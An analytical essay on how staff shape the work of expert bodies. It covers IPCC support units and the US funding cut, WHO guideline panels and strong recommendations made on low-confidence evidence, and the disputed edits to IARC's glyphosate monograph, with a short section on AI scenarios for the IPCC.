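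Some participants doubted that governments need to approve a new panel's summary line by line. They thought it might be enough for governments to approve the outline and comment on the draft, leaving the authors to decide the final text. This would avoid much political bargaining, but no one outside the drafting team would then have to agree to each sentence, so it would matter more who wrote the text. A panel that took this route would have a stronger reason to pay for technical support from a common fund, or at least to give both co-chairs their own staff.

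### What former staff say they did

Six former members of the units, Slade, Pathak and colleagues (2024), write in *Back to basics for the IPCC* that during the sixth assessment they coordinated seven reports, attended every meeting of the panel, the bureau and the executive committee, and contributed to the reports directly "as editors and authors". The IPCC formally describes its units as technical and administrative support, which would not lead a reader to expect that their members were also authors.

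People at the IPCC disagreed about who should be credited as an author. Some thought that everyone who made a substantial contribution should get credit, while others thought that junior or salaried contributors, including some unit staff, should not expect it. There was also concern that authors who could afford a research assistant could get the assistant listed as a lead author. Slade and colleagues report that chapter scientists, early-career researchers who help a chapter team, sometimes contributed as much as lead authors but usually did not appear in the citation. There were precedents both for promoting such people and for refusing. The worst of these disputes helped to delay the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of all three working groups. The IPCC announced that governments meeting in Bangkok in March 2026 had postponed a review of its principles and procedures, so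 clearer rules may take some time.

The former staff also describe units that are weaker than the Health Council's permanent secretaries in one respect, because very few staff carry over from one assessment cycle to the next. Everyone outside the secretariat is a volunteer or on a short-term contract. New staff receive no formal training beyond the written procedures and some guidance on topics such as uncertainty. Authors who have served before hold much of the practical memory, so a new head of unit can hardly cite past practice to a veteran of three assessments. On the other hand, the written rules leave a lot open, and Slade and colleagues say that being able to choose between conflicting precedents gave those in charge flexibility and did nothing to prevent inconsistent decisions.

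Both accounts come from people with something to gain. The former staff want recognition for people like themselves, and it helps their case to say that they wrote parts of the reports. They also present themselves as carrying out the bureau's decisions, which makes their influence sound smaller. Hughes argues that other scholars had overlooked the units, so she has a reason to stress their importance. The two accounts nevertheless agree that the units are central to the work and the secretariat is not, which is probably right. It is less clear how much staff changed what the reports concluded. Slade and colleagues give no example of a finding that staff altered, and Hughes's evidence is mostly about access and standing.

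Even the researchers who observed the IPCC most closely saw only part of the writing. For *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024) carried out more than 200 interviews and attended twelve meetings of lead authors during the sixth assessment, the first to which the IPCC had admitted researchers. The IPCC gave them no official access to the groups that wrote the chapters and the summaries, although some groups let them in anyway. To save authors' time, Slade and colleagues recommend drafting on shared professional software and archiving documents with proper version control. If the archive recorded who made each change, it would also show how much of the text comes from staff.

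### What the checks missed in 2007

A passage in the IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007, said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The IPCC admitted in January 2010 that the date had no sound basis. It came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article.

Anyone editing the passage had several chances to notice the problems. It said the glaciers would disappear by 2035, but the next sentence predicted that they would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by that year. An accompanying table gave the retreat of one glacier as about 135 metres a year, although the distance and dates in the same row give a rate of about 23. Reviewers queried the passage before publication, but the authors left it in.

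The same report stated that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lies below sea level, when the correct figure is 26 per cent. This mistake would have been harder for staff to catch, because a Dutch government agency had supplied the wrong figure and the text matched its source. The glacier date also matched its source, the WWF report, so to find that error someone had to question whether the source was good enough or do the arithmetic.

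The 2035 date did not appear in the summary for policymakers. The people who selected the summary's findings may deserve credit for that, or perhaps nobody proposed including the date.

The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review, which followed these errors, found the IPCC's review process thorough overall but concluded that authors on a tight schedule did not always consider comments carefully. The unit's staff worked full-time on the report, but the authors were responsible for their sources, and it was not clearly the staff's job to trace a doubtful claim back to a magazine. The scientific officers Christ requested might have done this, since she wanted them to help with grey literature, but she asked for them after the report was published.

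The episode suggests that staff were not quietly rewriting the chapters. An editor who reworked the glacier passage closely would probably have noticed two incompatible predictions in consecutive sentences. However, this is only one chapter, and the units have grown since.

The council also blamed the chair and the secretariat for the IPCC's slow response to the errors. It recommended an executive committee and an executive director. Governments created the committee in 2011 and made the heads of the units advisory members, but a Secretary, not an executive director, still runs the Geneva office. The secretariat took on a larger role in dealing with the press.

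### The United States stops its support

In the seventh cycle the United States hosted the unit for Working Group III. Merner's *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting* (2025) reports that Katherine Calvin, co-chair of the group, was chief scientist of the US space agency NASA, and that nine of the unit's ten staff were American. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* cites press reports that from 14 February 2025 the staff still had their jobs but could do no work for the IPCC. NASA said it was following guidance to end "non-essential consulting contracts". Merner adds that the stoppage also sidelined a second American unit, at the weather and oceans agency NOAA, which provided editing, graphics and production.

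Ten days later, governments met in Hangzhou, China, to negotiate the outlines of all three working group reports. The Trump administration kept Calvin and the US delegation away. An experienced IPCC contributor, quoted anonymously in Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*, called the units the "core machinery" of the working groups and said somebody would have to fill the hole. Governments still agreed on all three outlines that week, possibly because the drafts were ready before the staff had to stop work.

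It is not clear who took over. Jesse Keenan, an author of the sixth assessment, told Scientific American that the consulting firm ICF held the contract for technical support and that another country could pay it to continue. In an October 2025 budget paper, the IPCC (2025) thanked twelve governments, including Malaysia, Norway, Singapore and, still, the United States, for supporting technical support units, but it did not specify which working groups they supported. Malaysia is a likely contributor to Working Group III because it is the home of Calvin's fellow co-chair, Joy Jacqueline Pereira. NASA fired Calvin, but she remained co-chair. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said in August 2025 that he saw "no route to her leaving", according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

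American scientists replaced their government's support more easily than the unit did. When the State Department cancelled its process for nominating authors, ten universities and the American Geophysical Union set up their own. Universities already pay the scientists they nominate, whereas a unit needs funding for ten salaries for several years. The seventh cycle has 46 American authors, down from 210 in the fifth. Pamela McElwee, who helped coordinate the nominations, told Inside Climate News that the lack of federal support did not fully explain the fall.

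The United States also stopped paying into the IPCC's central trust fund, which is separate from the money for the units. Carbon Brief estimates that it had provided around 30 per cent of voluntary funding. Its last reported payment, of about 1.4 million Swiss francs, came in November 2024. According to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, by April 2026 the loss of US money had left a gap of $2 million in an annual budget of about $9 million, and the IPCC was covering the gap from reserves. Five or six countries could close it with less than half a million dollars each. In January 2026 the US government announced that it was leaving the IPCC. The IPCC responded that participation was voluntary and remained open to every UN member, regardless of any announcement.

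Working Group III has since fallen behind the other two. Its authors met online in 2026 while the others met in person. An IPCC official attributed this to travel restrictions in the Middle East, according to the Pacific news agency PINA. UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock* reports that in October 2026 Working Group III was still finishing its first draft while the other groups were about to send theirs out for review. The loss of experienced staff may well have contributed to the delay, but the group also faced the travel problem and has the most politically contested subject.

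Disagreement among governments threatens the timetable more than the shortage of staff does. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three reports by 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake" of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and others want more time, and say that haste would harm the science and overburden reviewers. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth since 2024 to end without a timetable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Nearly 120 authors then signed an open letter promising to carry on regardless. Down To Earth (2026) reported that on 4 December governments agreed the budget for 2027, which lets work on all the planned reports continue, but again deferred the timetable. They will return to it at their next in-person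 meeting, and a session is due in Singapore in March 2027.

### Software that could do the staff's work

AI systems can do some of the work that staff and research assistants do for the IPCC, such as searching the literature, summarising it and checking that chapters agree. Slade and colleagues suggested that the IPCC look into AI tools to help authors cope with the number of papers, including those not in English. Authors without assistants need this help most. In the sixth cycle, authors from developing countries who relied on a UN library service could not run their own searches. They had to send requests to librarians and wait, and the library lacked some papers. The IPCC (2026) has since reported wider access to the literature for these authors and more support for chapter scientists.

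*Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) describes what might happen by 2030, depending on how far people trust AI and how much of the work it does. The scenarios are meant as thought experiments, not forecasts.

| Scenario | Trust in AI | Work done by AI | Consequences for the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | High | Most | AI agents screen new papers continuously and update draft chapters; authors check the results |
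| Superior truth machine | High | Some | People direct the search, but outsiders use AI to look for omissions and produce rival "shadow" reports |
| Anticipatory resistance | Low | Some | Authors struggle to keep up with the literature by hand while knowing that tools could help |
| Public backlash | Low | Most | Some chapters refuse to use the tools, and critics cite any use of AI to discredit the report |

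The four people who wrote the scenarios all hold posts in the seventh assessment, one as a vice-chair of Working Group III. They know the work first-hand and would also benefit from anything that lightened it. They do not argue for wholesale automation. They think the IPCC exists partly so that hundreds of scientists and then governments can reach a shared understanding by arguing over the text, and that software that produced the same text faster would not achieve this.

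"Rise of the agents" describes software doing drafting work that staff would otherwise do. A busy author may find it as hard to reject a fluent draft from a machine as one from a colleague. Someone must also choose the databases, write the instructions and decide what the system should leave out. Buck and colleagues warn, for example, that confining agents to databases of peer-reviewed work could exclude grey literature and Indigenous knowledge. If the technical support units set up the tools, their staff could gain influence over the selection of evidence while losing routine work.

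Buck and colleagues imagine AI agents that keep a detailed log, open to authors, reviewers and the public, so that outsiders could trace how a paper entered or dropped out of a chapter. Nobody keeps such a record of what human staff read. AI could also reduce the advantage of wealthy countries. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which scientists who were not native English speakers needed 91 per cent more time to read a paper and 51 per cent more to write one, and translation tools would help these scientists most. A ban on AI might therefore protect the advantage of authors who already have human assistants.

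Any general policy on AI needs the consent of all the member governments. In February 2025 they approved a workshop on AI and other new technologies in assessments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In October 2026, at the Addis Ababa meeting where they failed to settle the timetable, they agreed on a process to ensure that the IPCC uses AI appropriately. The IPCC statement quoted in Down To Earth gives the purpose of the process but not its rules, leaving open whether AI may draft text and whether the units will have to publish a record of what the AI did.

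## World Health Organization guidelines: dividing the work between staff, reviewers and panel

The same people in an IPCC support unit may plan a report, edit it and write parts of it. Since 2007, WHO has tried to keep these jobs separate when it produces guidelines, which recommend how to treat patients or what health policies to adopt. It changed its procedure after three researchers asked WHO managers how they arrived at their advice.

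### Experts around a table

For *Use of evidence in WHO recommendations* (2007), Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim interviewed the directors of WHO departments, or their chosen representatives, between September 2003 and February 2004. Sixteen of these departments, with almost 1,000 staff in total, issued formal recommendations and produced close to 180 reports a year. The researchers also examined four guidelines, on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood illness. They chose treatment guidelines because good evidence was most likely to exist for treatment.

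Nearly every department convened a meeting of experts. Only a few commissioned a systematic review, in which researchers search for and appraise all the relevant studies by a stated method. Some departments did part of the work in house, or had a small task force draft recommendations for experts to look over. Background papers followed no common standard, and the invited experts sometimes wrote them. Only one director reported grading the quality of the evidence. Three of the four guidelines had no section on methods, and the fourth had less than a page. One director said that experts who had to reach consensus usually settled on the least that everyone could accept or on the views of the strongest participant. Another expected no harm from the advice "since the recommendations were made by the top experts".

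Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, which published the study, called it "a pretty seismic event", according to Imaging Technology News (2007). The study's criticism that no director reported using WHO's own rules for writing guidelines was a little harsh, because WHO had approved those rules only in 2003 and at least one department had started its guideline before they came out. The study also contains little evidence of whether staff or experts had more influence on the advice, and an outsider could hardly have determined this when so few searches were documented.

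### Who does what since the reform

WHO set up its Guidelines Review Committee in 2007. The Director-General appoints the members, who include WHO staff and can include outsiders. The committee must approve every guideline twice, first as a plan and then as a finished text. WHO's cancer agency evaluates hazards under a separate procedure.

The department that wants a guideline first forms a steering group of WHO staff. According to *Gender balance in WHO panels for guidelines published from 2008 to 2018*, this group sets the scope, drafts the key questions and picks the panel, the methodologists and the outside reviewers. *Development of WHO Recommendations for the Final Phase of Elimination and Prevention* reports that, for malaria, staff from the malaria programme and other departments drafted the questions and selected a panel of 12, which then finalised the questions and ranked the possible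 outcomes by importance. Each question names a population, an intervention, the alternative to it and the outcomes that matter.

A separate team then searches the literature and summarises the evidence on each question. A methodologist, a specialist in assessing evidence who sometimes co-chairs the panel, helps members turn these summaries into recommendations. The panel, officially the Guideline Development Group, typically has 10 to 20 experts from outside WHO. They decide on each recommendation by consensus or vote. The steering group writes up the recommendations and drafts the rest of the guideline. Outside reviewers comment, and the panel approves the final version before it goes back to the committee.

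Formally, the members of a WHO panel decide before the staff write, whereas in staff drafting the text comes first. This should weaken the advantage of writing the first text, but staff still control the choice of questions and members at the start. WHO added a check on the questions for its childhood obesity guidelines. *Synopsis of the World Health Organization Guidelines on Childhood and Adolescent Obesity* reports that the steering committee released its first list of questions for public comment before the panels discussed it.

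The review committee's approval also partly consists of staff checking other staff. Sinclair, Isba and colleagues evaluated the reform in *World Health Organization Guideline Development* and found that guidelines had improved markedly. But they also learned from interviews with 20 staff members that some departments persistently bypassed the procedures.

### Two separate judgements

WHO panels rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which Oxman helped to develop. WHO adopted it in 2003 but used it widely only after the reform. Under GRADE, a panel makes two separate judgements that experts tend to merge in discussion.

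One judgement is how much confidence to place in the estimated effects of a treatment: high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high and evidence from observational studies as low. The rating falls if, for example, the studies are small or badly run, have conflicting results or concern different patients from those the question is about. It can rise if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

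The panel also judges whether to make the recommendation strong or conditional. A strong recommendation is meant for all or almost all patients in the situation it describes. A conditional one means that the benefits probably outweigh the harms, but the right choice may differ between patients or countries. In deciding this, the panel also considers costs, people's preferences and, in public health, factors such as feasibility and fairness.

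A panel can therefore have excellent evidence and still make only a conditional recommendation, perhaps because the benefit is small and the treatment expensive. GRADE's developers discourage strong recommendations when confidence in the evidence is low or very low, but they accept them in five kinds of situation. One is when the possible harm is grave. For instance, weak evidence that testosterone could make prostate cancer spread is enough for a strong recommendation against giving it to men who have the disease.

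### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Alexander, Bero and colleagues (2014), in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence*, collected 116 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. In 43 of them, the panel had used GRADE to rate both confidence in the evidence and the strength of the recommendations. Those 43 guidelines contained 456 recommendations.

| Confidence in the evidence | Strong recommendations | Conditional recommendations |
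|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 4 |
| Moderate | 79 | 21 |
| Low | 95 | 63 |
| Very low | 65 | 79 |
| Total | 289 | 167 |

Of the 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55 per cent) rested on evidence rated as low or very low confidence. Alexander's doctoral thesis, *Clinical practice and public health guidelines* (2015), adds a quick update from August 2013, in which the figure was 52 out of 64.

That proportion overstates the problem. Alexander, Brito and colleagues (2016) reviewed each of the 160 recommendations and judged that 25 fitted one of the five accepted situations, 33 had better evidence than the panel had recognized, and 29 were statements of good practice with plenty of indirect support. The remaining 73, about a quarter of all the strong recommendations, should have been conditional by the standards of GRADE, which several of the researchers had helped to develop. Critics object that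 GRADE was designed for clinical decisions and fits public health less well.

### What panellists and methodologists said

To find out why panels did this, Alexander, Gionfriddo and colleagues (2016), in *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations*, interviewed 13 people who had worked on such guidelines. Eleven had chaired panels as experts on the subject and two were WHO officers. Many of them distrusted conditional recommendations altogether, and one said such a recommendation "isn't worth the paper it is written on". They feared that a health ministry with a tight budget would fund what WHO strongly recommended and drop the rest. This fear may be exaggerated, since an early study cited in the paper found that strong recommendations were adopted more often but that a substantial share of conditional ones were also adopted.

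Other reasons were specific to a treatment. Panels did not want to cast doubt on something doctors had done for decades, or saw no reason to avoid a strong recommendation when a measure was cheap and harmless. One panel strongly recommended massaging the uterus to treat bleeding after childbirth, since it cost nothing and caused little discomfort. Some panels misapplied the system. One rated the evidence for giving a preventive tuberculosis drug to children with HIV as very low because nobody had run trials in such children, although there were trials in adults. An interviewee thought the members had in fact been "more than moderately confident".

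None of the 13 was a methodologist, so Alexander separately interviewed five senior ones, each of whom had served on at least two WHO panels. They blamed conflicts of interest, including industry ties and political agendas, more than the panellists had. They also described the pressure of flying up to ten people to Geneva and expecting a result in two days. Some had not known that they were supposed to be co-chairs. One felt like a police officer, and another had to keep checking flow charts and other supporting documents because "they" kept turning weak recommendations into strong ones. Alexander attributes these changes to the panels, but WHO staff write up the guidelines, so they may have made some of the changes themselves.

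### Did anyone overrule anyone?

Panels resisted their methodologists, but the steering group normally brings in a methodologist from outside, so overriding one is not the same as overruling WHO's staff. If the staff had objected strongly, the Guidelines Review Committee could have refused to approve the text, but it approved the guidelines in the interview study.

Some testimony suggests that staff steered panels. One methodologist said that those who issue the invitations prefer "compliant" experts, who go along with the organiser in the hope of being invited back. An interviewee from the panels said that political pressures might lead "bosses to push panelists" towards strong recommendations. These charges are serious, but each comes from one anonymous person and neither is tied to a particular guideline.

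The Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists, has figures close to WHO's without WHO officials to steer its panels, which makes both explanations less necessary. Of the 357 recommendations it made between 2005 and 2011, 58 per cent were strong, and 59 per cent of those were made with low or very low confidence in the evidence. By contrast, only 17 per cent of the recommendations in a set of international guidelines on allergic rhinitis were strong, which Alexander thinks may reflect a strong chair and firm handling of conflicts of interest.

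The most likely answer is therefore neither. Experts who have spent their careers on a disease want countries to act on it, and so do the officials who run WHO's programme against it. Neither group has much reason to insist on weaker wording. Staff could still have contributed to this agreement, since they choose the experts.

The counts would also miss any influence staff have through their choice of questions. Of the 456 recommendations, 400 were in favour of the intervention the panel had been asked about. This may be because staff mostly ask about measures they already expect to recommend, or because it makes sense to spend a panel's time on promising ones. A record of what the steering group hoped for before each meeting would help to distinguish these explanations.

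WHO has responded to the findings. Alexander helped write its guidance on the problem, and its handbook for guideline developers now has a chapter on strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence. His counts end in 2013, so they cannot show whether panels have since changed their practice.

### Watching a panel decide

In *Going into the black box* (2024), Ingold, Gomez and colleagues followed the 2019 update of WHO's guidelines on HIV testing. They observed 16 meetings, including the two days in Geneva when the panel made its decisions, and interviewed 13 participants. Heather Ingold, who led the study, was a WHO staff member, which gave her access to meetings closed to outsiders but may also have made some interviewees more guarded.

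Participants praised the preparation as unusually careful for WHO, but the evidence did not match what the panel needed. The four systematic reviews concentrated on whether ways of offering tests worked, and in two of them the reviewers looked no further once they had found randomised trials. Much less work went into cost, feasibility and what patients wanted, though these mattered a great deal in the meeting. The panel had also given high priority to outcomes that turned out to have little or no evidence. Because the meeting considered only the priority outcomes, members did not see the evidence on others.

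Members filled the gaps left by the narrow reviews with their own experience and opinions, which made the choice of members more important. One interviewee thought that two panels could look at the same evidence and recommend different things, which suggests that whoever frames the question does not fully control the answer.

WHO had no formal, transparent procedure for choosing panel members. About half the members had sat on the previous panel in 2015, and the department asked WHO's regional and country offices to suggest others. One official had heard colleagues working on other guidelines rule someone out as too difficult, but said this team preferred to invite likely opponents because they would then at least understand the decision.

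Members also differed in how well they could read the evidence. One called the GRADE instruction "some sort of crash training", and interviewees found the evidence tables long and full of footnotes. A panellist who has trouble reading the evidence depends on the methodologist, much as a generalist depends on a panel's research staff.

Funders of HIV programmes attended the Geneva meeting as observers. They could talk to panel members over coffee and dinner, although Ingold and colleagues saw no attempt to influence anyone. WHO staff disagreed about whether funders should have been there.

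### Guideline work after the cuts

WHO lost its largest donor when the United States withdrew, and other governments also reduced their support. WHO cut its 2026–27 budget by 21 per cent to $4.2 billion and merged 67 headquarters departments into 36, according to Think Global Health. Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026) reports that 1,241 posts had gone by early 2026. These totals do not show how many of the departing staff had worked on guidelines.

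WHO has continued to produce guidelines since its funding was cut. In September 2026 it listed 68 guidelines and vaccine papers that it had published or planned to publish in 2026 and 2027. Nine of them come from the department for HIV, tuberculosis, hepatitis and sexually transmitted infections, even though the United States had paid for 75 per cent of WHO's work on HIV and sexually transmitted infections, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. At least one guideline seems to have come out early. WHO had scheduled its advice on insulin for adults with type 1 diabetes for spring 2027, but Samantaroy (2026), in *WHO Issues First Guidelines On Type 1 Diabetes For Adults*, reported what appears to be its publication in November 2026. However, much of the work on the guidelines published in 2026 was probably done before the cuts, and about 50 of the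 68 are due in 2027.

The cuts may affect which guidelines WHO writes more than how many it writes. Ingold and colleagues found that WHO had no central way of setting priorities, and that departments often took requests for guidelines, and the money to write them, directly from donors. WHO now says it selects topics by public health need, the state of the evidence and the wishes of member states, among other things. A department that has lost its core funding will still find it hard to turn down a donor who offers to pay for a particular guideline. The donor would then influence the guideline's question before the steering group met, without sitting in on a panel.

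## The cancer agency's glyphosate review: who changed the draft?

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), a semi-autonomous part of WHO in Lyon, expects its experts to write its reports, called monographs, which assess whether something can cause cancer. WHO's guideline panels, by contrast, leave much of the writing to staff. In March 2015 an IARC panel classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as probably carcinogenic, and American cancer patients cited the finding when they sued the company. Monsanto obtained a draft of the monograph through the litigation. The news agency Reuters compared one chapter of the draft with the published version and found that it had changed considerably, but nobody would say who had made the changes.

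### How the agency prepares a monograph

IARC's *Preamble* (2006) set the rules for the glyphosate review. IARC staff make most of the early choices. Every few years an advisory group recommends substances to review. The 2014 group, with 21 members from 13 countries, proposed more than 80, including glyphosate. The secretariat then chose the five that the panel would review in March 2015, according to a briefing by the agency's director (IARC, 2018). Staff also select the panel, known as the working group, in consultation with other experts. They look for scientists who have published on the subject and have no conflict of interest. Staff then search the main databases for studies and send members the results six months before the meeting.

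Members then write preliminary papers on their assigned sections and add studies from their own searches. Staff compile the papers and circulate them. The group meets in Lyon for about eight days. For the first few days, four subgroups revise the papers on exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in animals and how the substance might act. The whole group then reviews the subgroups' drafts and agrees on a classification, by consensus if it can. No section carries an individual author's name.

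Other people at the meeting have narrower rights. Invited specialists have relevant knowledge but also a conflict of interest, so they may join the discussion but not draft text about cancer data. Observers, including some from industry, may speak only when a chair lets them. Staff take part in all discussions and may draft text or prepare tables and analyses if a chair asks. After the meeting, the agency checks the text against the original studies, edits it and publishes it. The Preamble sets no explicit limit on this editing.

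The classification reflects the strength of the evidence, not how dangerous the substance is, so processed meat and plutonium are both in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans". Group 2A means probably carcinogenic and Group 2B possibly carcinogenic. The working group rates the human and animal evidence separately, using terms such as "limited" or "sufficient", then combines the ratings into a classification, which it can adjust based on the evidence on mechanisms.

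### Eight days in Lyon

The working group met on 3 March 2015 to review glyphosate and four other pesticides. Monsanto's lawyers later questioned Matthew Ross, a member of the subgroup on mechanisms, under oath. The **Videotaped Deposition of Matthew Ross** includes an email that the subgroup's chair, Ivan Rusyn, sent four days before the meeting to the staff member responsible for the review. The email was about a new review article, co-authored by a Monsanto scientist, that summarised 14 animal studies, half of them previously unavailable. Rusyn wrote that he was not surprised the industry could produce a "relevant" publication under pressure, and noted that the journal had accepted it within seven weeks. Ross testified that he had found Rusyn objective.

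On 9 March, the second-to-last day, Rusyn emailed his subgroup the ratings so far, which put the evidence on glyphosate as "limited" in both humans and animals. He questioned the animal rating because two studies showed a significant effect. Ross remembered a lot of debate in the full group about whether the animal evidence was limited or sufficient, and further analysis of the data. He did not remember who had argued for which rating.

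The group settled on "sufficient" evidence in animals, which, with limited evidence in humans, put glyphosate in Group 2A. Limited evidence in both would ordinarily have meant Group 2B. But Ross's subgroup considered the evidence on mechanisms strong and had met over coffee to discuss asking for an upgrade, so glyphosate might have been placed in Group 2A anyway. IARC (2015) published the full text on 29 July, more than four months after the meeting.

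### What Reuters found

*Reuters' *In glyphosate review, WHO cancer agency edited out ‘non-carcinogenic’ findings* (2017)* compared the draft and published versions of the animal chapter, which runs to just over ten of the monograph's 92 pages. It was the only chapter that the court no longer kept confidential. Reuters counted ten significant changes. Each one removed a conclusion that glyphosate had not caused tumours, or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. The main changes were these:

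| Evidence | Draft | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Industry studies summarised in the review article (six changes) | The investigators' conclusion that glyphosate was not carcinogenic | A comment that the group could not evaluate the study because too few data were available |
| A 1983 mouse study | No statistically significant link with cancer | A new calculation that found a significant link |
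| Pathologists' re-examination of the 1983 study | Their unanimous view that glyphosate had not caused abnormal growths | Sentence deleted |
| A second mouse study, on a cancer of the blood vessels | "Not significant" in either sex | A new calculation that found a significant increase in males |

IARC (2017) rejected the article's claims, replying that most of the differences concerned the review article, whose conclusions the draft had merely repeated. It said the working group had decided at the meeting that the review article did not contain enough information to check those conclusions, and had revised the text. The agency also said that its staff "do not draft or revise the Monograph text".

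The campaign group U.S. Right to Know accused the reporter of bias towards industry in *Reuters report that IARC ‘edited out’ findings is a false narrative* (2017). It later added that documents released in 2019 showed she had close ties to Monsanto. That is a reason to be careful with the Reuters article's framing, but the agency did not dispute that the text had changed.

### Were the changes justified?

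The agency has a good defence of the six changes about industry studies. IARC's published monograph lists what the review article lacked, such as details of the statistical methods, the choice of doses and the animals' survival. It lists the same gaps for all seven previously unavailable studies, including two in which the article reported significant increases in tumours in mice, so the exclusion also removed evidence against glyphosate. The monograph still reports that some of the excluded studies found no significant increase, so readers lost less than Reuters's account suggests.

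The new calculations are harder to judge. In the second mouse study, four of the 50 males on the highest dose developed the blood-vessel cancer, and none of the 150 other males did. The difference between the highest-dose group and the 50 untreated males narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, because chance alone would produce it about 6 per cent of the time. The working group used a trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all four groups. On that test, chance would produce such a result less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The result could therefore be correctly described as either "not significant" or "significant", depending on the test.

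The 1983 study is weaker evidence because its result depends on five kidney tumours. There was one in the untreated group, none at the lowest dose, one at the middle dose and three at the highest, in groups of 49 or 50 males. The trend was significant (P = 0.034), and the group stressed that such tumours are rare, since a historical database showed only one among 725 male mice of the same strain. But one of the 49 untreated mice in this study had a tumour too. Trend tests are a standard method, but applying several tests to many kinds of tumour will produce some significant results by chance. It would help to know whether the group chose the test before or after seeing the data.

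The deletion of the sentence about the pathologists is the hardest change to defend. The working group used the tumour counts from the pathologists' re-examination to conclude that there was a significant increase. It was entitled to disagree with the pathologists, but it should have told readers that they had seen no effect of glyphosate.

Critics and regulators have objected to the result as a whole. Tarone (2018) argued in *Conflicts of interest, bias, and the IARC Monographs Program* that the classification rested on a flawed summary of the rodent studies. In 2016 a joint UN and WHO panel found glyphosate in food unlikely to pose a cancer risk, which is a separate question from whether it can cause cancer at all. The European Food Safety Authority contradicted IARC directly when it found a carcinogenic hazard unlikely. None of these disagreements shows that anyone altered the draft in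 bad faith.

### Who made them?

The agency attributes the changes to the working group as a whole and says they cannot be traced to any particular scientist. Reuters asked 16 members about the changes. Most did not reply, five said they could not answer questions about the draft, and none would or could say who had made the changes. Charles Jameson, who chaired the animal subgroup and later became an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, testified that he did not know who had made them, when or why. His answer is surprising because a subgroup chair leads the revision of the chapter and can ask staff to draft text.

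The agency's statement that staff do not draft or revise also fits poorly with its rules, which let staff draft at a chair's request. Perhaps no chair asked in 2015, but the agency did not say so. The director repeated the blanket denial in a briefing three months later.

Ross's testimony gives some support to the agency's account. He recalled that people were still analysing the animal data during the meeting, which suggests that the new calculations were made then and not during the months of editing afterwards. Members most likely made, or at least approved, the important changes in Lyon, but the testimony does not establish who ran the calculations or wrote the sentences. Critics have suspected Christopher Portier, an invited specialist who worked part-time for an environmental group, of exerting undue influence. The agency responded that he was not part of the working group and that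 no participant, including Monsanto's observer, had reported any attempt to do so. Ross did not recall whether Portier had joined the debate over the animal evidence.

### Could an outsider tell?

In the published monograph, square brackets mark the working group's own comments and calculations, so a careful reader could tell that the new significance results did not come from the original investigators. But the brackets do not show that a calculation was missing from the draft or that a sentence had been removed from it. The agency also attributes all bracketed text to the working group, even if a staff member drafted it.

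Outsiders learned about the changes only because of a lawsuit. The agency had tried to keep such material private. *Scientific American*'s "WHO Cancer Agency Asked Experts to Withhold Weed-Killer Documents" reported in 2016 that the agency had cautioned members against releasing documents requested under American freedom of information laws.

### Should drafts be public?

IARC (2016) argued that scientists must be free to debate evidence openly and critically. A member who knows that a lawyer will read her first draft may avoid writing down a tentative view or hesitate to change her mind. This worry is realistic, since Monsanto's lawyers questioned Ross at length about a single email and a coffee break. *Spinning Science and Silencing Scientists* (2018), a partisan report by House Science Committee Democrats but one based on Monsanto's internal emails, described a campaign to discredit the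 classification, including through ghostwritten scientific articles. Confidential drafts are also common elsewhere. The US National Research Council, for instance, keeps its draft manuscripts and reviewers' comments private.

The agency kept its drafts confidential, but Monsanto, the company with the most at stake, had an observer in Lyon with access to all of them. The agency's director cited this as evidence of openness. Those without access were mainly independent scientists, journalists and the public.

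One reason to publish a record is that it would let readers check the panel's reasoning. If a group adds a calculation that supports its conclusion, readers can ask why it chose that test and whether it tried others. A record would also protect members and staff from false accusations. The agency could have answered Reuters with a dated entry instead of an account that outsiders could not verify. Some other bodies publish more. The European Food Safety Authority told Reuters that anyone could follow its assessment of glyphosate from start to finish, and the US Environmental Protection Agency published a 1,261-page transcript of a three-day meeting of its advisers.

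Publishing every draft with names attached would probably make members more guarded and give lawyers more material to use. A better compromise would be to publish a list of substantive changes with the monograph, giving the reason for each and stating whether a member, an invited specialist or a staff member proposed it, without naming the person. Members could still avoid disclosure by settling matters in private, and in a small subgroup outsiders might guess who was responsible. Even so, such a list would have resolved most of the questions about the animal chapter.

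### The rules since 2019

The agency revised its rules after a meeting in November 2018 attended by 21 outside advisers and 16 staff members from the agency and WHO (IARC, 2019). Staff thus helped discuss the rules that govern their own work, although the advisers made the recommendations.

IARC's *Preamble* (2019) requires a clearer record of how studies enter a review. Each monograph must give or cite the search terms and the inclusion and exclusion criteria. Staff carry out the initial searches and screen titles and abstracts. Members check that screening and read the full texts, and the group must record any reasons for exclusion. For regulated pesticides, companies can now submit unpublished studies through a regulator, provided they make enough information public for others to judge the studies' quality. Under this rule, Monsanto and other manufacturers could have tried to get the seven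 excluded studies considered by releasing fuller reports.

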